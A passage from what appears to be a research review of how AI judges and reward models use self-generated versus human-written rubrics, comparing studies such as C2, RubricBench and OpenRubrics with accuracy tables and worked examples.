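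The last row comes closest to a swap test on DeepSeek-GRM itself. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points on both benchmarks when it received the filtered principles, even though the filter should have made them unusually good. Perhaps the judge works best with the kind of principles it learned to write. The drop on Chat Hard is a net loss of six correct verdicts. The swap could have changed only six verdicts, or it could have made 40 correct verdicts wrong and 34 wrong ones correct.

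### Good and bad rubrics from the same model

*C2*, published in April 2026, examines the results that make up the average. It trained Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B to compare pairs of answers, rewarding correct verdicts and correct formatting. It then tested these judges on the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The untrained version of each model wrote the rubrics in a separate call, after reading the question and both answers.

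The researchers first measured how much one randomly sampled rubric changed the judge's confidence in the correct answer:

Δ = p(correct answer | question, answers, rubric) − p(correct answer | question, answers)

For both judges, most values of Δ were close to zero. The Tulu judge had many more large negative shifts than large positive ones, while the Qwen judge's large shifts were more evenly split between the two.

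This could mean that the judges ignored the rubrics, or that the rubrics contained little useful guidance. To find out which, the researchers sampled five rubrics per question and had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5. They classed rubrics rated 4 or 5 as high quality and those rated 1 or 2 as low quality, and kept 300 questions that had at least one of each.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
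|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The rubrics did affect the judges' verdicts. The Qwen judge's accuracy differs by 25.4 points between the low-quality and the high-quality rubric, so the swap must have changed at least a quarter of its verdicts, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the Tulu judge, the minimum is about a fifth.

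One low-quality rubric was for a request to find the common elements of two arrays "without using any extra data structures". One criterion was whether the code included a list to store the results, and another was whether it avoided such lists. No answer could satisfy both, so a judge that followed the rubric would have had trouble reaching a sensible verdict.

The 74.7% accuracy needs careful interpretation, however, because the rubric ratings depend on which answer is better. According to the description of the experiment, GPT-5 rated how well each rubric captured the request and distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. The printed prompt doesn't identify the preferred answer, so GPT-5 may have had to work it out itself. But rubrics biased towards the worse answer get the lowest rating, and rubrics that would lead any evaluator to the correct judgment get the highest.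 Sorting rubrics by these ratings therefore partly sorts them by the answer they favour. The result is good evidence that rubrics can change verdicts, but weaker evidence about how accurate a judge could be without a stronger model choosing its rubrics.

Some of these rubrics also begin with an analysis of the question, which the judge reads along with the criteria. In a rubric about making bubble solution, the analysis states that B is the better answer and that A wrongly recommends vinegar. Another rubric, for a mathematics problem, includes a check for whether the answer is 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. Replacing such a rubric changes both the criteria and the opinion it gives about the answers, and the judge may be following that opinion with little attention to the criteria. Removing the analysis and any stated solutions would have better isolated the effect of the criteria.

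The control condition also makes the near-zero average harder to interpret. The "without a rubric" prompt tells the judge to set out evaluation criteria before comparing the answers, so the experiment compares a judge that writes its own criteria with one that receives a rubric from an earlier version of the same model. If the two sets of criteria are similar, adding the rubric should make little difference, even to a judge that follows its criteria closely.

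### Training a judge to reject bad rubrics

The researchers' remedy, also called C2, trains a rubric generator and a judge using only ordinary preference pairs. It starts by labelling rubrics according to their effect. For each question, the untrained model judges the answers without a rubric, which gives the margin

m₀ = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The same model then writes 16 rubrics and judges with each one, which gives a margin m(r) for each rubric r. A rubric counts as helpful if m(r) is greater than both 0 and m₀, and as misleading if m(r) is less than both.

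Suppose the model gives the short sourdough answer a 60% chance of being better, so the margin m₀ is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A rubric about the cause of the smell raises the chance to 90% and the margin to 2.20, so it is helpful. A rubric about a friendly tone lowers the chance to 30% and the margin to −0.85, so it is misleading. A third lowers the chance to 55%, which makes the judgment slightly worse but doesn't reverse it, so it gets neither label. C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each question. If either kind is missing, C2 samples again, up to five more times.

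Tulu wrote both a rubric that led it to the right answer and one that led it to the wrong answer for 4,903 of 5,000 training questions, and Qwen did so for 4,648. This is striking evidence that self-written rubrics can control a verdict. But the researchers picked extremes from as many as 96 rubrics, and a judge whose reasoning varies might sometimes contradict itself in that many runs even if the rubric stayed the same.

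The rubric generator then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the helpful rubric more likely relative to the misleading one. The judge trains both with and without rubrics. When it receives a rubric, it must label the rubric helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. Its reward weights the correct choice at 0.6, the correct rubric label at 0.3, and the format at 0.1. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the software discards its choice of answer and runs the judge again without the rubric.

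The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

| Set-up | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge without a rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same judge with self-generated rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Trained judge with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |

C2 improved both judges. It uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment, but on RewardBench it stayed roughly two to three points ahead of the ordinary judge even when that judge used the same amount of text for majority voting. The researchers treat the larger model's rubrics as an upper bound, as is often done elsewhere with human-written rubrics. These rubrics raised Tulu's score by 15.4 points, so its verdicts evidently depend on the rubrics it receives. However, the larger model had also read both answers, and its rubrics could have conveyed its own assessment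 of them.

Training improved the rubrics as well as the scores. The researchers checked 80 rubrics from the original Qwen model and 80 from the trained generator, without knowing which model had written each one. The number of rubrics with only vague criteria fell from 27 to 4, and the number with no errors rose from 28 to 42. However, the number that added requirements beyond the user's request rose from 10 to 15, probably because the generator learned to use any criterion that would separate the answers.

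Even so, the judge's ability to reject rubrics contributed more than the better generator. On three of the benchmarks, the full Qwen system averaged 83.5. It scored 82.0 with the untrained generator and 81.2 with an ordinary judge in place of the critical one. Removing misleading rubrics from all the training lowered the average to 80.7. When the researchers cut the share of high-quality rubrics from 90% to 10%, the ordinary Qwen judge fell from about 73% to 52%, whereas C2 fell only from 76% to 70%.

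C2 deliberately makes the verdict depend less on the criteria. Its prompt says that a rubric may be wrong and instructs the judge to replace the faulty parts. This seems sensible, because a judge that follows every rubric will follow bad ones. But the training labels a rubric by the answer it favours, so the judge could learn to pick an answer first and then dismiss any rubric that favours the other as misleading. The rubric would then change the verdict only when the judge was already unsure. An experimenter could test for this by giving C2's judge a sound rubric that favours the answer it initially rejects.

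### Reversing a criterion

A more direct test turns a criterion into its opposite. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. Clinicians had written the original criteria. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote the reversed versions, and the researchers checked them by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read one answer at a time and decided whether it met the criterion.

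When given the opposite criterion, the judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases where Gemma had written the answers, and in 32.2% where Llama had. An answer that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one, so the verdict should have reversed each time.

In most of the remaining cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions of the criterion. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases, and the judge seldom passed an answer under both. Across both versions, about 91% of its verdicts on Gemma's answers and 81% of those on Llama's were "fail". At those rates, two unrelated verdicts would differ about 16% of the time for Gemma (2 × 0.91 × 0.09) and 31% for Llama. The observed rates are very close to these, so the results look much as they would if the verdict on the reversed criterion were unrelated to the verdict on the original.

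Some double failures may be correct, depending on how Mistral reversed the criterion. Suppose the original criterion requires the right starting dose of a drug. If the reversal requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. That answer would pass a strict negation, "does not give the right starting dose". The researchers' manual check makes careless reversals less likely, but the problem remains if they accepted opposites as well as strict negations.

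The judge was also poor at detecting changes in the answers. In another experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right only 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. The judge handled changes to both answers and criteria badly, so its trouble with reversed criteria doesn't show that it relied on the answers and ignored the criteria.

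The same study found that classifiers given a criterion but not the answer could predict the judge's verdict with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that led to failure. Some criteria are harder to meet, which could explain part of this. But if the judge also reacts to negative wording itself, then adding a "not" to reverse a criterion could make a "fail" verdict more likely whatever the answer contains.

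### Stronger reactions to changed criteria

Other judges respond to their criteria far more. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentGRM, a pairwise judge that receives a rubric but doesn't write a critique. Its intermediate steps are blends of word representations that the software feeds back into the model, and only the final choice is text. A separate generator wrote the rubrics.

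For each of 398 comparisons from RewardBench, another model, GLM-5.2, changed one criterion so that it favoured a particular answer. GLM-5.2 also paraphrased the original criterion, and a fresh call to the same model checked both edits. None of these calls included the correct labels or the judge's predictions. The paraphrase controls for the effect of rewording, while the changed criterion sets which answer the verdict should move towards.

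The edited criterion shifted the judge's preference towards the favoured answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. A shift of that size would raise an answer's chance of winning from 10% to about 92%. The paraphrase had a much smaller effect. The average doesn't show how many choices changed, because a large shift can also occur when the judge already preferred the favoured answer.

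Yuan and colleagues then restored the original rubric in the prompt but gave the judge the intermediate steps it had produced with the edited rubric. The preference still shifted by 2.75. Much of the criterion's influence on the final choice therefore came through those steps rather than directly from the rubric. For judges that write in ordinary text, the equivalent test would replace the critique and keep the criteria.

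*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Versions of Anthropic's Claude judged security reports on simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws in these systems, so they knew which reports were correct. With the judge and the reports fixed, changing the rubric's content moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%. Changing the judge to a different Claude model usually moved that share by only a few percentage points.

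The low pass rates came mostly from checks for things the task had never required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The rules for combining the checks lowered the rates further, because a report had to pass every check. For one rubric, allowing a single failure raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with no change to the judge's individual findings. But the judge also passed only 4.2% of correct reports when it read another demanding set of checks as a single paragraph and gave an overall verdict, so the combining rules don't fully explain the low rates.

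Asgari and colleagues used much newer judges than Bagaria and colleagues did, and checking whether a report contains a recommendation is easier than assessing medical advice. Both differences probably matter. Running the reversal test on the Claude judges would be a cheap way to see how a current model compares with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

### Removing the criteria

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026), Lin tested what happens when the marking criteria are removed. The questions came from Taiwanese national examinations, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did the marking, each at three levels of reasoning effort. A stronger model had extracted the official answers and marking criteria from the published exam papers.

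Lin compared three conditions on 12 questions: the full rubric, the official answer without the marking criteria, and neither. Agreement among the judges was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither, where 1 means that it makes no difference which judge marks an answer. Compared with the full rubric, marks were higher by 1.6% of the maximum with only the official answer and by 7.4% with neither.

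The criteria added nothing to the official answer, but this doesn't show that the judges ignored them. For example, an official answer that names two causes of coastal erosion already implies the criterion "names two causes". To test whether the judges would follow criteria, Lin would have had to supply some that conflicted with the official answer.

Lin's finding also has little bearing on questions without an official answer. Three of the 12 questions asked for essays for which the exam boards publish no official answer. The six AI-written essays received almost the same mark as each other in every condition, even when removing the criteria left the judges with no guidance. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin had no human marks to show which.

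When the judges lost the official answer too, they could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could answer themselves. They did much worse where they needed the official answer. A supplied standard seems to matter most when the judge can't reconstruct it. That fits *C2*'s near-zero average, since a model's own rubric mostly contains what a closely related judge could have written itself. It also fits DeepSeek-GRM's large improvement on verifiable questions when it received the correct answer.

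### How the results fit together

These experiments measure different things, so a small number in one doesn't contradict a large number in another.

The average effect of self-written criteria can be small even when individual rubrics cause large gains and losses, as may have happened with RM-R1. In *C2*, high-quality rubrics raised the Qwen judge's accuracy by 13.7 points and low-quality ones lowered it by 11.7. If a quarter of rubrics were high-quality, a quarter were low-quality and the rest had no effect, the average would be a gain of only 0.5 points (0.25 × 13.7 − 0.25 × 11.7).

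The effect of good criteria depends on how the experimenter finds them. DeepSeek's filter used the correct labels, and GPT-5's ratings depended on which answer was better. Both show that some criteria lead to better verdicts, but a judge that writes its own criteria must choose them without that information.

A reversal test measures whether a judge's verdict follows the stated criteria when they are reversed. A judge could follow them perfectly and still gain nothing from writing its own, because it might have applied the same criteria without writing them down. Criteria might also improve accuracy mainly by adding reasoning text, in which case reversing them might not change the verdict.

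*C2* reports changes in probability, while Yuan and colleagues report changes in log-odds. When a judge's probability is already close to 100%, a rise in log-odds from 4 to 6 moves it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Some of *C2*'s near-zero shifts could therefore be sizeable in log-odds, though they wouldn't have changed the verdict.

### Criteria written in the same pass

Almost all of this evidence concerns criteria that arrived from outside the judgment, unlike the ones DeepSeek-GRM normally uses.

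| Experiment | Judge | Who wrote the criteria | Same pass as the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemma | Judge itself, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-GRM | Unclear for the judges' own; otherwise no |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-GRM | Judge itself, then GPT-4o | Yes before the swap, no after it |
| *C2* | Trained Tulu and Qwen judges | Untrained or trained copies of the same models, or Qwen3-32B | No |
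| Bagaria and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Clinicians, with reversals by Mistral-7B | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | LatentGRM | Separate generator, with edits by GLM-5.2 | No |
| Asgari and colleagues | Claude models | A researcher or Claude Opus | No |
| Lin | GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | Examination papers, extracted by GPT-5.6 Sol | No |

Only DeepSeek's experiment with its own judge starts with criteria that clearly came from the same pass, and DeepSeek reports only the net change in accuracy.

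A judge might treat criteria it wrote itself differently from criteria it was given. In training, DeepSeek-GRM wrote its judgments after principles it had just written, so it may follow them more closely than GPT-4o follows a list in its prompt. But a judge that wrote its criteria to justify an early preference might keep that preference when the criteria changed. The evidence on supplied criteria can't show which effect is larger.

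An experimenter could test this without retraining the judge. The judge would write its criteria as usual, and the software would stop it before the critique. The experimenter would edit the list, leave it in place as though the judge had written it, and let the judge continue. For the sourdough answers, the experimenter might replace the criterion about brevity with the demand for the history of bread and give it most of the weight. Unedited and paraphrased lists would serve as controls.

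I suspect a strong judge would change its verdict fairly often, because current models readily apply the criteria they are given. I am less confident that this holds for a 27-billion-parameter judge from 2025 whose printed scores don't always follow the weights it has just assigned.

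## How generated criteria compare with human ones

Low-quality rubrics made the judges in *C2* less accurate. Researchers can look for faults in generated rubrics by comparing them with rubrics that people wrote for the same questions.

### What goes wrong

Generated criteria are often generic. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compares physicians' rubrics from HealthBench with rubrics generated by Qwen3-14B. In one conversation, someone in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians want the answer to cover specific dangers, such as a prolapsed cord, and to explain that the staff can help to stabilise her while she waits for transport. The model's rubric includes urgent transfer, but also criteria that would suit almost any emergency, such as acknowledging uncertainty and not playing down the urgency.

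The same rubric also assigns negative points to five things a good answer should do, so under HealthBench's scoring an answer loses points for doing them. The five positive criteria total 17 points and the five negative ones −17, so a judge that applied the rubric literally would give 0 to an answer that met all ten. Mistakes like this may help explain why the same physician-written answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own.

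Redundant criteria count the same quality twice. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* includes a 33-item rubric for the request "Write me an essay about monkeys." Item 18 covers how monkeys maintain biodiversity through their interactions with other species, and item 20 covers how they facilitate it through the same interactions, so an essay with a paragraph on ecology gets credit twice.

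A generated rubric can also miss the requirement that decides the comparison. In an example from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks.

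Other criteria reward style that nobody requested. In one puzzle from *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, there are ten apples today and one was eaten yesterday, and the task is to work out how many are left. The rubric rewards "narrative or imaginative elements" in the explanation. Another rubric is for a sales email that should be as short as possible. Its first draft set a limit of 100 words, but the final version dropped the limit and grew to 30 items, including ones that reward an analogy, a case study, statistics and a metaphor. One item still rewards brevity, but an email that satisfied the other 29 would be very long.

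### The gap on RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such faults. They took 1,147 labelled pairs of answers from existing collections, keeping only hard pairs that met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the request had several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents needs to avoid jargon. The second was that the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. The third was that AI judges' reasoning about the pair contained at least two distinct errors.

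Nine expert annotators wrote the rubrics as lists of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. They saw the requests but not the answers. Two annotators worked on each request independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only what both supported.

The judges then compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves from the request, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
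|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Some judges score below that because the worse answer was often chosen for its appearance. RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter judge, which normally writes its own rubrics for chat questions, scored 44.6%.

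Across the seven judges tested, human rubrics beat self-written ones by 22 to 28 points, and the gap was nearly as large for the stronger judges as for the weaker ones. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators were also more accurate with human rubrics (92%) than with rubrics written by Gemini (61%). Much of the gap therefore comes from the generated rubrics themselves, not just from how well the judges use them.

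The gap was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of the safety comparisons right with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. In one case, a user asks for a sexualised description of a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated rubric checks whether the answer supplies the requested details, so it penalises a refusal.

A judge can have good human-written criteria, apply them correctly, and still not base its verdict on them. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that Answer B failed this requirement but chose B anyway because its explanation was better.

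These pairs are deliberately unusual, so the 22 to 28 points don't apply to everyday questions. On ordinary benchmarks, self-written rubrics can even lower scores. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 without a rubric and 78.5 with its own over the sections of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

#### More computing power

Pooling more judgments helped DeepSeek-GRM a little, but sampling more rubrics hardly helped on RubricBench. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the model revise its rubric repeatedly didn't help either.

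Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 75.4% with two human criteria drawn at random to 85.3% with eight. Even two human criteria helped far more than 32 generated rubrics.

A good criterion that rarely appears has little effect if the others outweigh it. Suppose one in ten generated rubrics includes a criterion for the missing interest rate. Of 32 sampled rubrics, at least one will almost certainly include it (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%), but about 29 won't. Sampling more rubrics makes the result more stable but not more correct.

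#### Matching the criteria one by one

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics criterion by criterion. Rubric recall is the share of human criteria that at least one generated criterion matches. Their hallucination rate is the share of generated criteria that match no human one. Structural F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and (1 − hallucination rate).

Suppose a human rubric for the sourdough question has four criteria: the cause of the smell, the next step, a check for mould, and brevity. A generated rubric has three: the cause, a friendly tone, and clear writing. Its recall is 1/4, its hallucination rate is 2/3, and its F1 is about 0.29.

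| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Even the longest lists missed about half of the human criteria. CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because it starts from high-level criteria that people chose.

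### Writing a rubric and applying it

A model could write good criteria but apply them badly, or the reverse. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) separates the two steps in a framework called GER-Eval. A model first writes criteria for a whole task, such as summarising news, with a rating scale and instructions for each criterion. It then scores individual texts by those criteria in separate calls. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old.

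Depending on the model and prompt, 59% to 94% of the distinct generated criteria corresponded to a criterion in the human rubric. This is much better than on RubricBench, but the test is easier because most models will list "coherence" as a criterion for summaries, while far fewer will include a requirement for an interest rate.

The researchers measured consistency by having each model score the same texts twice, with and without scored examples in the prompt. Averaging their figures over the five models gives the following agreement between the two sets of scores.

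| Task | Model's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 76% | 85% |
| Following instructions | 75% | 78% |
| News summaries | 63% | 60% |
| Biomedical summaries | 64% | 60% |

On dialogue, all five models were more consistent with the human rubric, and the differences on summaries are small and vary by model. These figures don't really support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics more effectively than human ones.

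The difference between tasks is clearer, as models handled conversation fairly well but had trouble where scoring required expert knowledge. High agreement can also be misleading. GPT-4o's two sets of scores for biomedical summaries agreed 92% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.53, which could happen if GPT-4o gave nearly every summary the same score.

When models scored dialogue by a human rubric, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8. For biomedical summaries, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.30. Better criteria wouldn't have fixed these low correlations, since the models already had the human criteria. In RubricBench, by contrast, judges apply human criteria quite well but don't generate them on their own. DeepSeek's own error analysis looks more like the biomedical case, since most of the principles were right but the judge couldn't apply them.

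### Learning criteria from close comparisons

*Support Vector Rubrics* attributes the RubricBench gap to models writing rubrics that describe a good answer, since both answers in a hard pair may fit the description. The method instead prompts a model to identify what separates the preferred answer from the rejected one in labelled pairs, and collects the resulting criteria in a bank of about 1,000.

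A small network reads the request and selects criteria from the bank. The judge, which needs no retraining, then compares the answers on each one. The margin between answers a and b is

F(x, a, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

Here αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to request x, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's finding. The finding is +1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes and 0 otherwise, with 0.25 added if a is better on that criterion or subtracted if b is better. Suppose a criterion about avoiding unrequested material has a combined weight (α × w) of 0.5 for the sourdough question, and one about friendliness has 0.3. Only Answer A passes the first, so z is 1.25. Both pass the second, but B is friendlier, so z is −0.25. The margin is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.55, so A wins.

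Training fits the network and the weights with the same loss as a scalar reward model, using F as the difference in scores, and adds a penalty for selecting near-duplicates. It then finds the pairs that the system gets wrong or only narrowly right. These resemble the support vectors that fix the boundary in a classical classifier, hence the name. A model writes a plausible but inferior answer for each of these pairs, and the next round draws new criteria from the hard cases.

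With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0% with self-written rubrics, 82.8% with this method and 83.1% with human rubrics. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%. Replacing the question about differences with the usual one about good answers lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Giving the selected criteria equal weight lowered it by 18.5 points, so choosing the right criteria isn't enough if minor ones can together outweigh the decisive one.

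The method still learns from about 36,600 human-labelled comparisons from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. The developers removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the tests, but the two sets may still reflect similar preferences. On the ordinary benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2, compared with 87.0 for the same judge without a rubric. Those benchmarks left less room for improvement, but a test on hard pairs from an unrelated source would make the RubricBench result more convincing.

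Safety remained a weakness. The method scored 83.8% on RubricBench's safety pairs, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics, and it lowered the judge's safety scores on both versions of RewardBench. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria in the bank concern safety, because the training data contained few refusals.

### Splitting and filtering criteria

The method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* needs no preference labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample answers to a request, and a model drafts criteria after reading all eight. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into two narrower ones that should distinguish better between the answers.

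Filters then remove overlapping or contradictory criteria, and any that favour an answer from the weaker Llama-3-8B over one from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejections. The model-comparison filter assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, which the researchers acknowledge can fail when people prefer caution or brevity.

They also explain mathematically why redundancy matters. Suppose there are m equally weighted criteria, each of which favours the right answer by μ on average, with noise of standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most

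exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

If the results of m criteria have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the criteria are equivalent to only m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten criteria are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones and thirty to about 3.1, so the last twenty add very little. The method therefore reduces the influence of criteria whose results tend to be correlated.

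The results below are for GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3% |

Reading sample answers accounts for most of the improvement over a rubric written from the request alone. The full method scored 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Gemini's answers may contain knowledge that GPT-4o lacks, which the criteria then pass on to the judge. For a multiple-choice question about evidence law, one of the final criteria states the exception that settles the answer. Such a rubric is useful partly because it gives the judge the answer.

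The monkey and email rubrics show that splitting criteria can also increase the number of trivial requirements. *Support Vector Rubrics* reimplemented the method and reported a score of 57.6% on RubricBench, slightly below ordinary self-written rubrics. The score may understate the method, since a competing team rebuilt it without the original code. Still, it suggests that finer criteria don't help much if the decisive one is still missing.

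As a simpler remedy, Dhole showed the model 20 physician-written rubrics for similar questions. This raised the rank correlation between scores from generated and physician-written rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.47 for 20 random examples. The generated rubrics missed fewer of the physicians' criteria but were more repetitive.

### Is the human rubric the right standard?

People can reasonably disagree about what makes an answer good, so a generated criterion isn't wrong just because no annotator wrote it. Under RubricBench's very strict matching rule, a generated criterion must accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one, and a valid criterion that the annotators left out counts as a hallucination.

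Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the request, without comparing it with the human rubric. It gave 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones the lowest rating, which was for irrelevant or invented criteria. Even so, most of the generated criteria that matched no human criterion were probably relevant.

Human rubrics also contain mistakes. In the physicians' rubric for the labour question, one criterion rewards advising light pressure to help a prolonged labour along, and another appears to penalise the same advice. Siro and colleagues also cite research on "criteria drift", in which people form their criteria as they read the answers. The RubricBench annotators, who never saw the answers, might have written different rubrics if they had.

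Very different criteria can be equally accurate. *Support Vector Rubrics* and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 26.8% of RubricBench pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. Both were wrong on 42 pairs, not many more than the 33 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. In one case, the human rubric ranked a long email full of unrequested topics above a short one that did what the user asked. In another, the learned criteria ranked tips for improving a self-introduction above the rewritten text that the user wanted.

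But this objection doesn't explain the accuracy gap. RubricBench counts a verdict as correct if it matches a preference label from the original collections, not if it agrees with the new rubric, so a different but equally good set of criteria should have scored well. The learned criteria did, but the self-written rubrics did not. Some of their omissions, such as the interest rate needed to calculate savings, are also hard to defend as a matter of taste.

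Disagreement among people doesn't seem to explain all the differences between how AI judges and people apply criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that, on objective criteria, AI judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. On subjective criteria, the judges differed from people more than people differed from each other.

The rule-by-rule figures are harder to interpret because they lack a human baseline. RubricBench's annotators worked in pairs before the reviewer merged their lists, so the researchers could get one by applying the same strict matching to the two drafts. CheckEval's 53.8% would look poor if one expert's draft recovered 90% of the other's criteria, but would be close to human performance on that measure if it recovered 60%.

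## Training a separate model to write the rubric

Human rubrics work better than self-written ones, but people can't write one for every question, so several groups have trained a separate model to write rubrics for the judge.

### What separation changes

When one model writes the criteria and the verdict in a single pass, training it to give better verdicts also changes its criteria. If a separate model writes the rubric, the judge receives it as an input along with the question. A developer can finalize the rubric before anyone sees an answer and use it for every answer to that question. The judge then can't add a criterion about brevity to justify favoring a short answer.

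A developer can also give the writer its own reward by freezing the judge, sampling several rubrics for one question, and rewarding those that lead to correct verdicts. If a(r) is the chance that the judge picks the right answer when given rubric r, the writer's average reward is the average of a(r) over the rubrics it writes. Training then rewards or penalizes only the text of the rubric.

If the rubrics don't affect the judge's verdicts, its accuracy a(r) is the same for every rubric r, and the writer has nothing to learn. So if training only the writer clearly makes a frozen judge more accurate, something in the rubrics must be affecting its verdicts. Training a single-pass judge can't provide this evidence, because it changes the criteria and the judging together.

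However, the reward still depends on the verdict, so the verdict-only incentive now applies to the writer.

### Learning rubrics from pairs of answers

*OpenRubrics* extracts rubrics from preference data. GPT-4.1-Mini receives a request and two answers, labeled as preferred and rejected. It turns the explicit requirements of the request into "hard rules", such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. It then lists what makes the preferred answer better and rewrites each point as a general "principle". The prompt rules out any criterion that mentions a concrete fact, name or topic.

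If Answer A to the sourdough question blames underfeeding, the model would have to write something like "The response identifies the cause of the problem". This keeps the rubric from giving away the answer, but it also forces the principles to be generic. One rubric for a character description lists original expressions and a consistent tone as criteria, which would suit almost any creative writing.

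The developers then filter the rubrics. They have Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judge the pair with the rubric, and drop the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. This filter has the same weakness as DeepSeek's, because a rubric full of empty phrases passes whenever the judge would have chosen correctly without it.

The developers then train one Qwen3-8B model to write these rubrics from the request alone and another to judge answers with them. The first model learns to imitate rubrics that were written with access to both answers, but it is given neither. If a criterion came from a quirk of one pair of answers, the model can only learn to guess it.

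Rubric-RM, a trained pair of models in which one writes the rubric and the other judges with it, averaged 70.1 over ten tests, compared with 57.7 when an untrained Qwen3-8B did both jobs. Because both the writer and the judge were trained, the difference in scores doesn't show how much the rubrics improved.

A comparison without any training shows the effect of the rubrics more clearly. Across ten tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 when it judged directly and 71.3 when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini. About 70% of the total gain came from two of the tests. The score rose from 13.2 to 42.5 on one of these, which covers precise instructions, but fell from 89.6 to 79.6 on ordinary chat. Rubrics seem to help most when a request contains explicit rules that a judge might overlook.

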